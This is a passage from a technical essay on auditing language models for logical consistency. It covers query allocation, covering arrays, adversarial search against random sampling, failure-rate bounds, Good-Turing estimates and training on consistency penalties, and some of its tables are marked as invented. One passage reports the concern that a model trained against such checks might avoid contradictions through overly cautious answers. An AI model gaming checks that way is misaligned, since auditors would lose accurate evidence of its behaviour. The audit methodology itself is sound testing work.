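The 2.7% figure depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on dividing up this kind of variance, therefore treats the choice of acceptable prompts as a substantive decision rather than a technical one. The gap that Hasan and colleagues found between "incorrect" and "not correct" suggests that negation may also be more sensitive to wording than an exam is.

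Ignoring variation in wording makes a large audit's results look more certain than they are. Messing ran simulated evaluations based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The usual 95% confidence intervals, calculated from one prompt and one AI judge, had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that particular prompt and judge.

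No single number of wordings is always enough, so *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the number by experiment. The tester runs a reference model on 100 variations of a prompt, draws smaller random sets from them, and finds the smallest size at which the results nearly always match those of the full set. The paper suggests requiring the average score and its variance to be within 0.01 of the full set's values with a probability of at least 90%. The number needed differed between models and between test sets. The number for a smaller Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one, so an auditor may be able to run this experiment on a cheaper model, although one pair from the same family is limited evidence.

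The auditor can use the standard deviation between wordings to estimate roughly how many wordings they need. To be within one percentage point of the average 90% of the time, they would need about 11 wordings if that standard deviation is 2 points and about 68 if it is 5. This counts only the error from wording, so they would also need enough tuples.

Repeating the same wording is usually the least useful way to use queries. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 95% of the time. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), no more repeats are needed once the average variance within a question, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between questions. Estimating how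 often a single prompt fails takes more repeats. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), such estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses.

An auditor who wants to find paraphrase failures has a different reason to add wordings, because each one gives the model another chance to contradict itself. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with a single consistent answer kept falling as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. A paraphrase failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tested.

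Some of these queries can be skipped. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small classifier to predict which items would get the same verdict in every wording. Skipping the extra wordings for those items cut the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99. An auditor using this method to estimate a failure rate would still have to test a random sample of the skipped items, since the classifier may miss some failures.

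### Dividing queries to find failures

An auditor who wants to find as many violations as possible should compare relations by violations per query. In the earlier example, this is 0.20/2 = 0.10 for Negation, 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for AndOr, and 0.01/3, or about 0.003, for And, so every query should go to Negation. The 10,000 queries would cover 5,000 tuples and reveal about 1,000 violations, compared with 533 under Neyman allocation.

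But a thousand Negation failures may have only a few causes. Suppose they come from five underlying faults, such as misreading "fails to", and each fault affects 4% of tuples. The first 100 tuples, which take 200 queries, have a 92% chance of revealing all five. Nearly all the failures found with the other 9,800 queries would be near-duplicates of earlier ones. If And has a single fault that affects 1% of tuples, using 900 of those queries to test And instead would give a 95% chance of finding it.

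The simplest remedy is a quota. If the auditor reserves 60% of the queries for Negation and 20% for each of the others, they can expect about 600 violations of Negation, 25 of AndOr and 7 of And. The total is about 370 lower than if every query went to Negation, but most of the lost violations would have been repeats. The auditor can also set quotas for topics and wordings.

A *bandit rule* adjusts the division as results come in. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler must choose between playing the best machine so far and trying the others. Thompson sampling, the idea behind *TS-Neyman*, works here too. For each relation, the auditor draws a plausible failure rate based on the results so far and divides it by the cost per tuple, then tests the relation with the highest ratio.

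For this purpose, the auditor should count only new kinds of failure. To decide whether a failure is new, they can shrink it and compare the remaining questions with those from earlier failures. Suppose 200 Negation tuples have revealed five distinct faults. That is 0.025 new faults per tuple, or 0.0125 per query. AndOr also produces 0.0125 violations per query, so if all of its failures are still new, the rule would begin to move queries to AndOr. Standard bandit rules assume that each option's success rate stays the same, but here it falls as the auditor finds the common faults, so it makes sense to give recent results more weight.

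Quotas and bandit rules can still miss a failure that appears only in a particular combination of features, such as conditional questions about prices. A *covering array* is a list of tests in which every pair of options from different features appears together at least once. The table shows one for four features with three options each.

| Test | Relation | Topic | Wording | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
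| 1 | Negation | Elections | Plain | Percentage |
| 2 | Negation | Weather | Formal | Odds |
| 3 | Negation | Prices | Irrelevant remark | Decimal |
| 4 | And | Elections | Formal | Decimal |
| 5 | And | Weather | Irrelevant remark | Percentage |
| 6 | And | Prices | Plain | Odds |
| 7 | Cond | Elections | Irrelevant remark | Odds |
| 8 | Cond | Weather | Plain | Decimal |
| 9 | Cond | Prices | Formal | Percentage |

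The four features have 81 possible combinations, but these nine tests include all 54 pairs of options. The reduction grows with the number of options. Ten relations, ten topics, five wordings and four formats give 2,000 combinations, and 100 tests can cover every pair.

One tuple per test is rarely enough for a language model. If a bad pair of features makes the model fail on 20% of tuples, a single tuple will usually miss the problem, while 14 tuples have a 96% chance of catching it. The array may also miss failures that require three features at once, since the nine tests include only a third of the possible triples. The array works best as a first pass, after which the auditor can run more queries on the combinations that failed.

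An auditor who wants both an estimate and a list of failures can use half the budget for each. With 5,000 queries for the estimate, the standard error of the average in the earlier example rises from 0.39 points to 0.55, which is often acceptable because it leaves 5,000 queries to search for failures.

### Choosing relations by search or from past results

Some researchers let a search algorithm choose which relations to run. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) started with 240 relations built from 42 ways of altering a text, such as swapping letters or inserting words, and also allowed up to four alterations at once.

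The algorithms searched for groups of 3 to 30 relations that changed many outputs while using few tokens. Each alteration's score was the share of outputs it changed multiplied by the similarity between the original and altered texts, to discourage alterations that ruined the text. An alteration that changed 68% of outputs with a similarity of 0.11 would score 0.07, while one that changed 33% with a similarity of 0.87 would score 0.29.

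Hyun and colleagues compared four genetic algorithms with random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using sentiment analysis and summarisation. Genetic algorithms keep the best groups, mix their members and make random changes. All four did significantly better than random search for both models and both tasks, and most of the differences were large. One of them, MOEA/D, found the groups with the best scores, but it took about 13 to 19 hours per run on sentiment analysis, where the others took roughly 4 to 6, and nearly ten times as long as the others on summarisation. A simpler algorithm that combined failures and token use into one score performed nearly as well.

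The search used about 3.5 million tokens per run, even though it saved and reused the model's answers. For a single audit, that could use more tokens than the selection saves, so this approach makes sense mainly when the auditor will use the chosen relations many times. Three alterations appeared among the best groups for both models and both tasks: replacing letters with digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding random words, and substituting synonyms. An auditor could try these first without repeating the search. But they are all text perturbations, so the results don't show whether a genetic algorithm would choose well among negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities.

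An approach that takes fewer resources is to order the relations by their past results. In *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021) start with the relation that revealed the most faults in an earlier version of a program. They then remove those faults from the list, choose the relation that revealed the most of the remaining ones, and repeat. This prevents the method from choosing several relations that reveal the same faults.

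They planted faults in three ordinary programs: BBMap, which aligns DNA sequences; IBk, which classifies data; and LingPipe, which finds biomedical terms in text. The table shows how many more faults their ordering found than a random ordering did.

| Relations run | BBMap (8 in total) | IBk (11 in total) | LingPipe (10 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218% | 187% | 29% |
| 2 | 93% | 121% | 12% |
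| 4 | 26% | 76% | 4% |
| 7 | 5% | 29% | 0.5% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 218% gain applies only when the tester runs a single relation on BBMap. It disappears when they run all eight, since the order no longer matters. Ordering also helps more when the relations differ greatly in how many faults they catch. On BBMap, individual relations caught between 3% and 60% of the faults, so the first choice mattered a lot. On LingPipe, even the worst relation caught 58%. *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2024) reports the same pattern for a later method. With one relation, that method found 216% more faults than random ordering on BBMap, but only 2% to 16% more on three other programs.

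Other versions of this approach order relations by how much of the program's code each one runs. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022) explain in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization* that this doesn't work for machine learning, because one input can run all of the code, while what the program has learned lies in its data. They measured how different the two sets of input data in each relation were, and tested the relations with the largest differences first.

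*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 11 relations that should leave the tone of a response unchanged, such as removing a person's ethnicity from a prompt. Ordering the relations by differences in the text improved fault detection by 22% over random ordering. But on GPT-4, the first relation in this ordering revealed faults in only 2% of tests, compared with 26% for the first relation in an ordering based on known faults. The method would have been a poor guide for a tester who could test only one relation. One of the relations, called "selective negation", changes "a male applicant" to "a female applicant", which is not a logical negation.

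Past results are useful only if the same relations remain effective. The relations that Cho and colleagues tested varied little in effectiveness between the three language models and more between tasks. But most of those relations were small changes to a text, and the logical relations compared earlier ranked differently from model to model. An auditor can use the previous audit to decide which relations to test first, but should still test every relation on a small random sample.

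Neyman allocation and bandit rules come from statistics, and covering arrays and relation ordering come from software testing. None of these methods appears to have been tested on a consistency audit in published work. Audits of logical relations have so far used simpler designs. Paleka and colleagues gave most of their forecasters the same number of tuples for every check, and Andrews and Sarkar reused each answer by fitting all the events together. An auditor with saved answers from an earlier audit could test the methods without new queries, by replaying the answers in the order each method would have selected them and counting the distinct failures found after, say, 1,000 queries.

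## When does adversarial search beat random sampling?

After deciding how many tuples of each kind to test, an auditor still has to choose the particular questions. Random sampling picks them without regard to how the model has answered so far. *Adversarial search* uses the model's earlier answers, or measurements from inside the model, to pick the next tuple, aiming for a larger violation. Hyun and colleagues used genetic algorithms to select kinds of relation, but this section covers searches for individual questions. These searches do best when large violations are rare and finding smaller ones helps locate them.

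### The search loop

In each round, the auditor proposes tuples, queries the model, scores the violations and confirms that the relation holds. The auditor then alters the highest-scoring tuples to get the next round's proposals. The table shows two rounds of an invented search on Negation. Each negation adds "It is false that" to the front of the original statement.

| Round | Statement | Credence | Credence in negation | Gap | Decision |
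|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The bridge will open by June | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.03 | Alter |
| 1 | The bridge will open by December | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.02 | Drop |
| 1 | The bridge will fail to open by June | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.12 | Keep and alter |
| 2 | The bridge and the tunnel will both fail to open by June | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.18 | Keep |
| 2 | The bridge will fail to open by June unless the strike ends | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Reject |

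The last pair has the largest gap, but its negation is ambiguous. It could deny the whole statement or mean that the bridge will open on time unless the strike ends. If the auditor checked the wording only at the end, every later round would start from this faulty sentence.

The loop also needs a graded score. With yes/no answers, most tuples score zero, so the scores can't guide the search until it finds a contradiction by chance. If the model gives credences instead, a tuple with a gap of 0.12 is a better starting point than one with a gap of 0.02, even if neither counts as a violation.

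### Random and guided search in chess

The chess experiment by Fluri and colleagues is the clearest controlled comparison. Their genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random positions without pawns and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. In each generation, it selected high-scoring positions, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made a small random change to each, such as moving a piece. It restarted with new positions after at most 20 generations, and stopped once it had examined 50,000 positions. Because the boards had no pawns, rotation still shouldn't have changed the evaluation after any of these alterations.

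The table compares three runs of this search with 50,000 random positions. Leela used 1,600 search nodes, a setting that controls how far it looks ahead.

| Change in evaluation | Random | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
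| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The better method depends on the tolerance. Random sampling found more changes above 0.05, and the two methods did equally well at 0.1. Above 0.5, adversarial search found changes at about 100 to 250 positions, four to ten times as many as the 25 found by random sampling.

Random sampling's lead on small changes may come partly from how the researchers measured them. In their main experiment, they took the largest change over seven rotations and reflections, while the genetic algorithm used only one rotation. If random sampling also used all seven in this comparison, it had more chances to find a change in each position. It would also have needed eight evaluations per position instead of the search's two, so the comparison would understate the search's advantage on large changes.

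The counts don't show how many separate faults the search found. A full set of 20 generations covers about 20,000 positions, so unless many sets stopped early, each run consisted of only two or three sets. Because positions within a set share ancestors, many of the 250 failures could be variants of a few.

Random sampling gets less useful as a model improves. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search 3,200 nodes instead of 400, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. A random sample would then have to be about seven times as large to contain as many failures.

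### Aiming at the most important fact

Fluri and colleagues also tested a small language model that predicts from the facts of a legal case whether the European Convention on Human Rights was violated. They used 500 cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the model's predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%.

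They then reworded the fact to which the model's final attention layer gave the most weight. This changed 50% of the "no violation" verdicts to "violation", and 7% of the verdicts in the other direction. The search took one step and needed no repeated queries, but it required access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access could remove the facts one at a time and see which removal changes the answer most, which would take one query per fact.

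The 50% figure doesn't apply when one fact is changed at random. But a lawyer who rewrote the whole case would also reword the most heavily weighted fact, so the random test may make the model look more stable than it would be in practice.

### Early searches for broken rules

Researchers were searching for logical contradictions well before the current generation of chatbots. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, studied natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote down five rules, such as "if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A". Each rule has the form "if X, then Y", and their score is

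max(0, p(X) − p(Y)).

A model that gives 0.9 to "A contradicts B" and 0.2 to "B contradicts A" scores 0.7. If X has two parts, as in a chain of implications, p(X) is the smaller of their probabilities.

The search replaced words, deleted phrases or inserted phrases from other sentences, and a separate language model filtered out improbable results. One pair was "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "A man is pushing something". Changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised the score from 0.01 to 0.92.

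The filter let some odd sentences through. In another pair, the search replaced a school hosting an event with a dog hosting one, which raised the score from 0.01 to 0.63. The contradiction is still real, because the rule holds for any two sentences, but few users would ask about such a sentence.

Random sampling would have been enough to show that these models were inconsistent. On ordinary sentence pairs, the three models broke the symmetry rule in 10%, 17% and 46% of the cases where they had predicted a contradiction.

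Minervini and Riedel used a simpler search and found that inputs that make one model fail can also make others fail. They scored every pair in a standard test set and kept the 100 on which one model, DAM, was least consistent. DAM's accuracy was 86% on the full test set but 47% on these pairs, tested in both orders. The other two models also did worse on them, dropping from 87% to 72% and from 81% to 56%. An auditor could therefore search on a model that is cheap to run and try the worst cases on an expensive one, though this evidence comes from small models all trained on the same task.

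### Language models that propose the tests

Newer searches use a language model to write the questions. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia facts that models get wrong. They started with 40 random paragraphs and had GPT-4o turn them into multiple-choice questions. When a model got more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, they retrieved the most similar paragraphs and tested 40 of those next.

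Across eight models, 38% of answers were wrong, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method. This is a much smaller gain than in chess. Wrong answers were already common, which left less room for improvement. AutoBencher adapts its questions too, so the gain over random questions may be larger.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, divide the effort between new topics and variations on earlier questions. To choose which earlier question to vary, they add a bonus for questions they have rarely tried:

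share of variants that failed + β√(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of times the search has varied the question, N is the same count for the question's parent in the search tree, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 0.5 and N is 100. A question with 20 failures in 40 tries scores 0.67, while one with a single failure in four tries scores 0.79. The search picks the second question because four tries are too few to estimate its true failure rate reliably.

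Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, depending on the starting benchmark, compared with 38% to 67% of questions from AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. The two methods also write and verify questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning from earlier answers.

ProbeLLM's questions cost up to ten cents each on average. At the price Li and colleagues paid for Jev, ten cents would buy more than 4,000 calls. For a model that cheap, an auditor who already has templates could run a very large random sample for the price of a short search.

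Song and colleagues and Huang and colleagues looked for factual errors, so they needed known answers. The same search loop should work for logical relations without an answer key if the score measures how far the answers violate a logical condition. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to checking consistency by searching for rewordings that change a model's answer.

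The researchers took 241 exam questions that Qwen3-32B, an open model, had answered correctly. A language model reworded them, and an automatic check removed rewordings that changed the task or gave hints. The researchers predicted each rewording's risk from how strongly the model had favoured the right answer, how much the rewording changed its internal state at layer 52, and how much that change had grown by layer 54. They kept the four riskiest rewordings per question, reworded them again, and repeated this for three rounds. They looked at the model's answers to the rewordings only after the last round.

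The failure rate was 12.6% for the first selection and 20.0% for the last. The model failed on 2.5% of rewordings chosen for low predicted risk. None of these groups is a random sample. In an earlier experiment with other questions and six fixed kinds of rewording, the same model failed 8.1% of the time, so by its last selection the search may have been finding failures about two and a half times as often as unguided rewording would.

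However, the search scored 25,691 rewordings, and each score required running the model through 54 of its 64 layers. Running the last ten would have given the answer itself. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the score could predict failures, and it did, but using it to guide the search saves little computation when the answer is a single letter. It could save much more on a model that reasons at length before answering, if the score still predicted failures there.

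### A bettor that learns which relations are genuine

Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network to choose which pairs of answers to bet on. Each time, it divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four used genuine relations, such as a statement and its negation. The other four were decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received the model's credences and a few surface features, such as shared words and negation words, but no labels marking the decoys. Its reward was the profit its bets guaranteed. A decoy's guaranteed profit is always zero because its two statements can be true or false in any combination.

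The betting network began by putting about 50% of its stake on genuine relations, the share expected by chance, and ended at 75%, with the four training runs ranging from 70% to 79%. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B at the same time to reduce the network's profit. The model became about as consistent on negation as it did when trained against a bettor that always made the best possible bets.

This is promising but limited evidence that a search can learn which relations to trust. The network's input didn't include which pairs were valid, but its reward was calculated using that information, and an auditor working with free text would need another source for it. The decoys were fairly easy to recognise, since unrelated statements usually share few words. Near misses, such as a minister resigning and a minister leaving office, would be a harder test. The bettor also chose among answers the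 model had already given, so it didn't reduce the number of queries.

### Why a guided search gives no failure rate

A guided search tests risky tuples more often than users would encounter them. Hu and colleagues found failures in 15.0% of the rewordings whose answers they examined, but they warn that this doesn't estimate the failure rate among ordinary rewordings.

An auditor can still use a risk score in an estimate by doing stratified sampling with bands of predicted risk, instead of relations, as the strata. The table gives the failure rates that Hu and colleagues observed, along with invented figures for how ordinary rewordings might be distributed.

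| Predicted risk | Observed failure rate | Share of ordinary rewordings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.36% | 70% |
| 5–10% | 5.11% | 10% |
| 10–25% | 11.21% | 10% |
| 25–50% | 19.28% | 5% |
| 50–75% | 39.54% | 3% |
| 75% or more | 57.40% | 2% |

With these shares, the overall failure rate would be 5.2%, about a third of the raw figure. The calculation works only if the rewordings tested in each band are a random sample of the ordinary ones in that band, and a search doesn't sample randomly. A genetic algorithm makes the problem worse, because nobody knows how likely it was to produce any particular question.

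### Faulty questions, noise and narrow searches

A search that rewards large violations also rewards faulty questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed tuples are faulty and score about 0.4, while no sound tuple scores above 0.3. If the search keeps the top 20, it keeps only faulty ones and generates all of the next round's proposals from them. In a random sample from the same generator, only about 3% of tuples would be faulty. Huang and colleagues criticise earlier automated methods for counting faulty questions as model failures.

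The best protection is to search over the original question and generate the related one with a fixed rule, as in the chess experiment. When a language model has to write the related question, the auditor should verify the relation before each selection.

Random variation causes a similar problem. Suppose a model is consistent on average, but the sum of its credences in a statement and its negation varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 1,000 such pairs, the worst will typically be off by about 0.17, and a search would select that pair even though its gap is only noise. Fluri and colleagues avoided this by running Leela in a deterministic mode. With a language model, the auditor can ask the selected questions again and report only the gap in the new answers.

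A search can also stay in one region and find hundreds of versions of the same fault. To counter this, Fluri and colleagues restarted with new random positions, while Song and colleagues removed each failed paragraph from the pool and dropped starting points that led to few further errors. ProbeLLM's questions on new topics serve the same purpose. When Huang and colleagues grouped the failures of DeepSeek-V3.2 by type, they got ten groups from ProbeLLM and four from existing benchmarks. Hu and colleagues, however, found many fragile questions but no new type of rewording that reliably caused failures.

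### Running a random arm beside the search

An auditor can tell whether the search's guidance helps only by comparing it with random sampling on the same budget. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 queries for Negation, enough for 5,000 pairs. The auditor first tests 2,000 random pairs, then uses the worst of them as the starting point for a search that tests another 1,500. The remaining 1,500 are new random pairs. The auditor uses only the 3,500 random pairs to estimate the failure rate.

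Both arms need the same tolerance and wording check, and whoever reads the reported violations shouldn't know which arm they came from. The search's budget has to include queries used on dropped proposals and repeated questions. Dividing that budget into five independent searches of 300 pairs each would show how much the result depends on chance. In chess, the share of changes above 0.5 varied from 0.2% to 0.5% between runs.

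The auditor should then shrink the failures and count the distinct faults in each arm, at several tolerances. If 20% of the random pairs fail, the second random sample will contain about 300 violations, and the auditor may learn more by sorting those than by searching for others. If the sample contains only one or two violations, a search is worth trying even if each pair costs more. If a search costs three times as much per pair because a language model has to write and verify every question, it needs to find new faults more than three times as often as the random arm.

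## What can be concluded when few failures are found?

Suppose an auditor draws 300 triples at random from all possible triples of 1,000 propositions, and the model passes every one. If the model's failure rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But there are about 166 million possible triples, so a failure rate of 1% would still mean about 1.66 million contradictions.

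For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tuples with no violations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the calculation to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. The limit is higher but still useful when a few violations are found. One violation in 300 tests gives an upper limit of 1.6%, two give 2.1% and five give 3.5%.

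A model that violates only 0.2% of tuples will still produce at least one violation in 45% of samples of 300. An auditor who wants to show that the rate is below 1% should therefore plan for more than 300 tuples. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates the sample size needed for a medical classifier that might label a critical case as routine, using a slightly stricter confidence level. To have an 80% chance of showing that this error is rarer than 1%, an auditor needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

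The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. *KinyaMed* points out that when a generator writes many test items from a few seed phrases, the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds. If an auditor builds 300 tuples from 20 base questions, and all the tuples from one base question pass or fail together, finding no failures lowers the limit on the failure rate only to 14%.

Testing more relations makes it more likely that at least one will show no violations by chance. A model that failed on 1% of tuples for each of ten relations would still get a clean result on at least one of them about 40% of the time, with 300 tuples per relation. Raising the sample to 528 tuples per relation reduces that chance to 5%. Pooling the results doesn't solve this, because finding no violations in 3,000 pooled tuples only limits the average failure rate to 0.1%. One relation could still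 fail on 1% of its tuples if the other nine never failed.

Clean results give little information about failure rates far below the limit. Kaur compares how likely a clean result is under two possible rates. With 520 tests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

### Failures outside the sample

A low average failure rate can hide failures concentrated on a few propositions. A model could fail on every triple that includes any of three propositions, nearly 1.5 million triples in all, and still have a 7% chance of passing all 300 random tests. A user who asked mainly about those three propositions would constantly run into contradictions. The 1% limit applies only to triples drawn the way the auditor drew them, so it does not cover this user's questions.

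Real failures can be concentrated in inputs that share one feature. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues used this pattern to estimate very low failure rates. They learned from a first round of tests which values tended to cause failures, sampled those values more often, and corrected for the oversampling. If a version is 50 times as likely to appear as it would be in a uniform sample, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed up to 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling for the same precision. The auditor must know how likely each question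 was to be drawn, which is easy when the questions come from a template with slots to fill. The technique also needs some failures to learn from, so it doesn't help if the first round finds none.

If the auditor knows how much more or less often users ask each kind of question than the auditor does, the same weighting can correct for the difference. It can't correct for kinds of questions that the auditor's generator never produces.

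An adversarial search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can be good evidence that a model is consistent. Kaur shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how differently the search performs on consistent and inconsistent models. If it finds a violation in 90% of badly inconsistent models and 10% of nearly consistent ones, an empty search is nine times as likely with a nearly consistent model as with a badly inconsistent one. If the figures are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Auditors can estimate these figures by running the search on models whose failure rates they know.

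### The chance of a new kind of failure

When an audit does find violations, the auditor may want to know whether more testing would reveal new kinds. Suppose 2,000 random tests produce 100 violations, which the auditor shrinks and sorts into 20 kinds. Six kinds account for 86 of the violations, and the other 14 kinds appeared once each. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. Here it is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. Since 5% of tests fail, about one in seven future violations would be of a new kind.

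This works because each of the 2,000 tests can be treated as if it had been run after the other 1,999. Exactly 14 tests would then have revealed a new kind of failure, because each showed a kind that no other test did.

The estimate depends on how the auditor sorts the violations. Treating every violation as its own kind would raise it to 5%, and calling them all "negation errors" would lower it to zero. It is also less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from N tests is off by at most

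1/N + 2.42√(ln 80 / N).

For 2,000 tests, the guaranteed margin of error is 11 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful when the estimate is 0.7%. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible case, and the usual error should be much smaller. The count of 14 failures would typically vary by about four between samples, or 0.2 percentage points.

Software testers use the estimate for fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to an ecologist's search for species in a rainforest, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. If the tester has found no bug, the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, because an input that exposed a first bug would count as a new species. An auditor who has found no violations could sort the passing answers into kinds and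 estimate a limit the same way, but the limit of 3 divided by the number of tests is simpler and doesn't depend on how the answers are sorted.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a fuzzer that learns from earlier inputs, and the estimates became more accurate as testing continued. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An auditor who runs a search alongside random sampling should therefore apply the Good-Turing estimate only to the random tuples.

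Auditors who keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this by imagining a bettor who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, such as 1%. In the simplest version, each test without a new kind multiplies the bettor's money by 1.01, and each new kind takes away 99% of it. If the true chance is 1% or more, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the bettor reaches that amount and conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance is below 1%.

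The bettor needs 302 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, only slightly more than the 299 needed when the number of tests is fixed in advance. But after a single new kind, the bettor would need another 463 tests to recover. Li, Hays and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over bettors who stake different amounts and start at different times.

In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheap automatic labeller for most sessions cut the number of careful labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Auditors of models with many rare faults may therefore have to accept a fairly loose upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure.

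### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

If each test gives a graded score, near misses provide information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test question, even when it usually refused. They converted each probability p to a score of −log(−log p) and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that scored at least as high. These points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to make forecasts for a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

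An auditor could extrapolate in the same way from the sizes of inconsistencies. Suppose that in 1,000 random negation pairs no gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, the hundredth-largest gap is 0.02 and the tenth-largest is 0.05. If each further tenfold drop in frequency also adds 0.03 to the gap, one pair in 1,000 has a gap of at least 0.08 and one in 10,000 has a gap of at least 0.11. At this rate, about one pair in 4,600 reaches the tolerance, so the auditor should expect violations despite the clean sample.

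This forecast could be wrong, because the line may bend beyond the data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the highest probability, across toxic prompts from real users, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tested. They show that it tends to be too low whenever users ask a rare kind of question missing from the test set. In a consistency audit, the missing kind could be an unusual wording of "not" that produces much larger gaps than any in the sample. Because a low forecast is weak evidence of safety, the method is most useful for warning of failures.

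### Models trained on the checks

Finding few failures is weaker evidence of consistency if developers trained the model on the same checks. Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency. They hope that models will learn to satisfy relations they weren't trained on, much as models trained on some instructions learn to follow others. They also warn that a model might avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, so they recommend training for helpfulness or accuracy at the same time.

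Dragonevskiy tested for both the hoped-for benefit and the danger on Qwen2.5-1.5B. He trained a control version only on true and false facts. For a second version, the training added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's answers to negation pairs and to the same question in Russian and English formats. A follow-up experiment reduced the penalty and added a Brier score for statements whose truth was known, to reward accuracy directly. The table gives averages over four training runs for the first experiment and ten for the second.

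| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Russian and English formats, mean profit | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Conjunction (not trained), mean profit | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 | – |
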